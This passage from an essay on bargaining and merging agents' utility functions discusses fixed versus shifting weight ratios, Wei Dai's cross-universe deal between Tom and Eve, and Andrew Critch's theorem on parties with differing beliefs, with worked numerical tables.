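Myerson's fixed weights require utility units that never change. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) adapts the argument to a solution that maximizes the sum of the parties' proportional gains, whatever their original units. According to its abstract, when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems, this solution is efficient before the lottery is drawn, unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, interprets the central condition as consistency over time.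 An arbitrator plans an outcome for each bargaining problem that might arise, and the plan's expected utilities must solve the expected problem. The scale for measuring gains must then be based on the whole lottery. If the successor sets a new scale after learning which problem it faces, it can lose this efficiency.

Peitler also tests whether a rule behaves like an agent that satisfies the VNM axioms. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution ranks a coin flip above giving the item directly to either person. Like the merged agent, an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a flip to both of its results, so neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution passes the test. Peitler gives two replies to the charge of unfairness. People may value a public coin flip for its own sake, which would make it a different outcome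 from a direct award, and an arbitrator can still use a coin to break ties.

### Tom and Eve

In 2014, Dai described a deal in which the parties exchange influence in one kind of universe for influence in another. In his example, Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it heavily. They think the universe is equally likely to support only 10^120 computing operations or at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents more than 7 trillion levels high.

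Tom promises to give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be the small one. Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be the large one. Eve expects to gain $450,000 and Tom expects to lose that amount, but the deal is still good for him if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe.

Dai considered what this implies for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that such a person imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote on what the person should do. While unlimited computation still seemed possible, the delegates who cared about using the universe's vast resources would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in larger ones. Under current physics, our universe appears to be a small one, so under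 that deal those delegates should have little say today. Yet Dai seemed to care about the resources of this universe, and he asked whether he should act as if the delegates had made the deal.

### One ratio for two universes

A weighted sum produces this kind of exchange without an explicit deal. Suppose L and B merge when R is equally likely to turn out to be 10 or 1,000,000, and they set the weights by expected range. L's expected range is (10 + 1,000,000)/2 = 500,005, and B's is very close to 1, so the weight ratio is about 500,000.

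The successor gives B resources until e^y equals the ratio, which happens at about 13.1 units. The small world has only 10 units, so B gets them all. Even the last bit B receives adds to the weighted sum at a rate of 22.7 per unit, compared with 1 per unit for L. In the large world, B gets 13.1 units and L gets the other 999,987.

L gives up the whole small world but loses only 5 units in expectation, or 0.001% of everything it could hope for. The same world accounts for half of what B could hope for.

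The table compares this with recomputing the weights by range after the parties learn R, with a lower fixed ratio, and with an equal division in either world.

| | B's resources, R = 10 | B's resources, R = 1,000,000 | L's expected resources | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed weights | 2.30 | 13.82 | 499,996.94 | 0.95 |
| Fixed ratio of 3,000 | 8.01 | 8.01 | 499,996.99 | 0.9997 |
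| Ratio from expected range | 10 | 13.12 | 499,993.44 | 0.99998 |
| Equal division | 5 | 500,000 | 250,002.50 | 0.997 |

Both parties do better under the ratio set by expected range than under equal division, as Tom and Eve do under their deal. Compared with recomputed weights, B gains and L loses 3.5 units. L might object to that loss, but a different fixed ratio, 3,000, is better for both parties than recomputing. It takes nearly 6 units from B in the large world, where B hardly misses them, and gives B a similar amount in the small world, where they matter to it.

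The same reasoning applies whenever the parties have the same beliefs and the successor divides resources between them in both worlds. If the ratios differ, B values another unit more in the world with the lower ratio than in the other world, whereas L values both equally. Both could therefore gain by trading resources across the worlds. A schedule that changes the weights simply because resources have grown leaves both parties worse off than they could be. The parties still have to choose a suitable ratio at the start.

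A fixed ratio is also easier to administer. If the schedule set different weights for small and large universes, the parties would have to specify what counts as large and who decides, and each would have a stake in the answer. With a single ratio, the successor needs only its ordinary estimate of what it can achieve.

The result still depends on the probabilities. If the large world had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, L's expected range would be about 110 and B would receive 4.7 units in either world. L would then keep more than half of the small world, because it would have much less to gain in the large one.

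### Deals that nobody made

Most replies to Dai concerned a person's moral views rather than a merger, but several bear on both. One commenter thought a parliament that can make deals could choose a single goal and follow it from then on, as long as the goal responds to later discoveries. A weighted sum with one ratio is such a goal. The commenter preferred conditional deals to unconditional transfers of resources. Another commenter answered that both sides would still support giving Tom's delegates less power in a small universe, so a responsive goal doesn't avoid Dai's conclusion.

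Someone also suggested that the problem might lie with the parliament model. Dai had become more sceptical of it too, but warned that other approaches would face the same difficulty. If a person's moral theories can't trade, she may choose an option that they all rank below an available alternative, but if they can, they may trade away their influence in universes like this one.

In a further reply, a commenter discussed whether the parliament should make each decision separately or choose a complete plan for all future decisions. Deciding separately misses exchanges between earlier and later decisions that every theory would welcome. Choosing a complete plan makes the parliament very hard to use, and the plan must also cover what happens when the person changes her mind about ethics. The commenter leaned towards the complete plan, with a branch for each way her moral beliefs might change.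 This choice is close to the one between narrow and broad normalization.

Others doubted whether a person could carry out such a deal. Someone who promised to make huge sacrifices for the far future if the universe turned out to be large might be psychologically incapable of keeping the promise, in which case she has no reason to honour the other half of the deal in a small universe. One of them also argued that the deal was unnecessary. A philanthropist who divides her money between near-term and long-term causes should give more to long-term causes if she learns that the universe is large, because they would then do more good.

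Keeping the promise is less of a problem for a successor the parties built to maximize a fixed sum. But a deal the parties made differs greatly from one they would have made. If L and B merged before learning R, L accepted the loss of the small world in return for a real chance at the large one. If they merge after learning that R is 10, L never had that chance, and B can't point to any agreement that entitles it to all 10 units. Dai suggested that a form of decision theory in which agents follow the policy they would have chosen before seeing the evidence might support such hypothetical deals. He also found the result counterintuitive and thought the theory might be wrong.

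In 2018, Dai returned to the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. He acknowledged that a total utilitarian might reject it "for various reasons", which he didn't list, and considered where else such a person might look for enormous value. For example, our universe might be a simulation inside a much richer one, which a future civilization might find a way to escape into or influence. Dai thought mistakes would be easy to make in such an attempt, so he wanted civilization to become more philosophically competent before trying.

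This possibility would make B less likely to get all the resources in the small world. Suppose the successor has learned that R is 10 and could spend one unit searching for a way to reach another million. Taking that unit from B lowers the weighted sum by 39, so the search is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than about 1 in 26,000. When expected range sets the ratio, B gets all 10 units only if the successor thinks it almost certainly can't reach a larger world.

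### Parties with different beliefs

A single ratio is efficient only if the parties agree about what is likely to happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch proves a theorem for parties that disagree. His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob reverses these probabilities.

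If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights produce this plan. With weights that add up to 1, the robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below one-third, splits the cake if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives Alice everything if it is above two-thirds. In every case, including ties at the boundaries, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

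Critch proves that an efficient successor must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs. As in the earlier bet on a new technology, it must also multiply each party's initial weight by the probability that party gave to what the successor has seen. If Alice and Bob begin with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice gets the cake.

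The proof replaces the two parties with a single imaginary agent. A hidden coin lands on Alice's side with a probability equal to her initial weight, and on Bob's side otherwise. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts, and likewise for Bob. A plan's expected utility for this agent equals the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob each expect from it. As the agent makes observations, it updates its probabilities for how the coin landed, and these become the new weights.

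Critch notes that the successor therefore acts as if observing the world could reveal whose values are right, though it does so only because the parties have, in effect, placed a bet. He suggests that people who feel they have discovered the answer to a moral question may sometimes be going through a similar process.

The relevant disagreement between L and B may be about growth. Suppose R will either stay at 2 or rise to 200, and the parties start with a ratio of 2.31. If one party gives growth a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.05, growth shifts the ratio tenfold towards the party that expected it more. Without growth, the ratio shifts the other way by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

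| Probability of growth | Ratio at R = 2 | B's resources at R = 2 | Ratio at R = 200 | B's resources at R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 2.31 | 0.84 | 2.31 | 0.84 |
| L 0.5, B 0.05 | 4.39 | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0 |
| L 0.05, B 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 23.1 | 3.14 |

If L is the optimist, the shifting weights raise L's expected resources from 100.16 to 100.26 by its own estimate, and B's expected utility from 0.57 to 0.73 by B's estimate. Both prefer the shifting weights to a fixed ratio. But if growth occurs, B gets none of the 200 units, even though giving B one unit would take only 0.5% of the total from L.

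If B is the optimist, it receives more after growth than it would under the fixed ratio. With the same starting ratio, L gets the whole benefit of the bet. Its expected resources rise from 11.06 to 11.56 by its own estimate, while B's expected utility stays at 0.57. With a starting ratio of 2.5, both would benefit, with L's expected resources at 11.48 and B's expected utility at 0.60.

In both cases, the weights change when one party expected the growth more than the other did. If both gave it the same probability, the ratio of the weights stays the same however much the feasible set expands. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) continues this work on shifting priorities.

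Small disagreements about probabilities can have large effects over time. Suppose L gives each of 500 independent events a 60% chance, B gives each 50%, and 300 of them occur. L's weight then rises by a factor of about 24,000 relative to B's, so B gets nothing unless its starting weight was more than about 24,000 times L's. The events needn't concern anything either party values, just as Alice and Bob don't care what colour the cake appears to be. A party that is unsure of its forecasts may therefore prefer a guaranteed reserve to a schedule that looks efficient by its current beliefs.

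The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its own mind. Critch considers this unrealistic if one party has made observations that the other hasn't. Alice might then want to learn from Bob's beliefs instead of betting against them, and could offer him a larger initial weight in exchange for what he knows.

Parties may also misstate their beliefs. When L is the optimist in the example, B already gets nothing after growth, so it loses nothing by claiming that growth is impossible. The false claim raises the ratio at R = 2 from 4.39 to 4.63, and B's true expected utility from 0.734 to 0.745.
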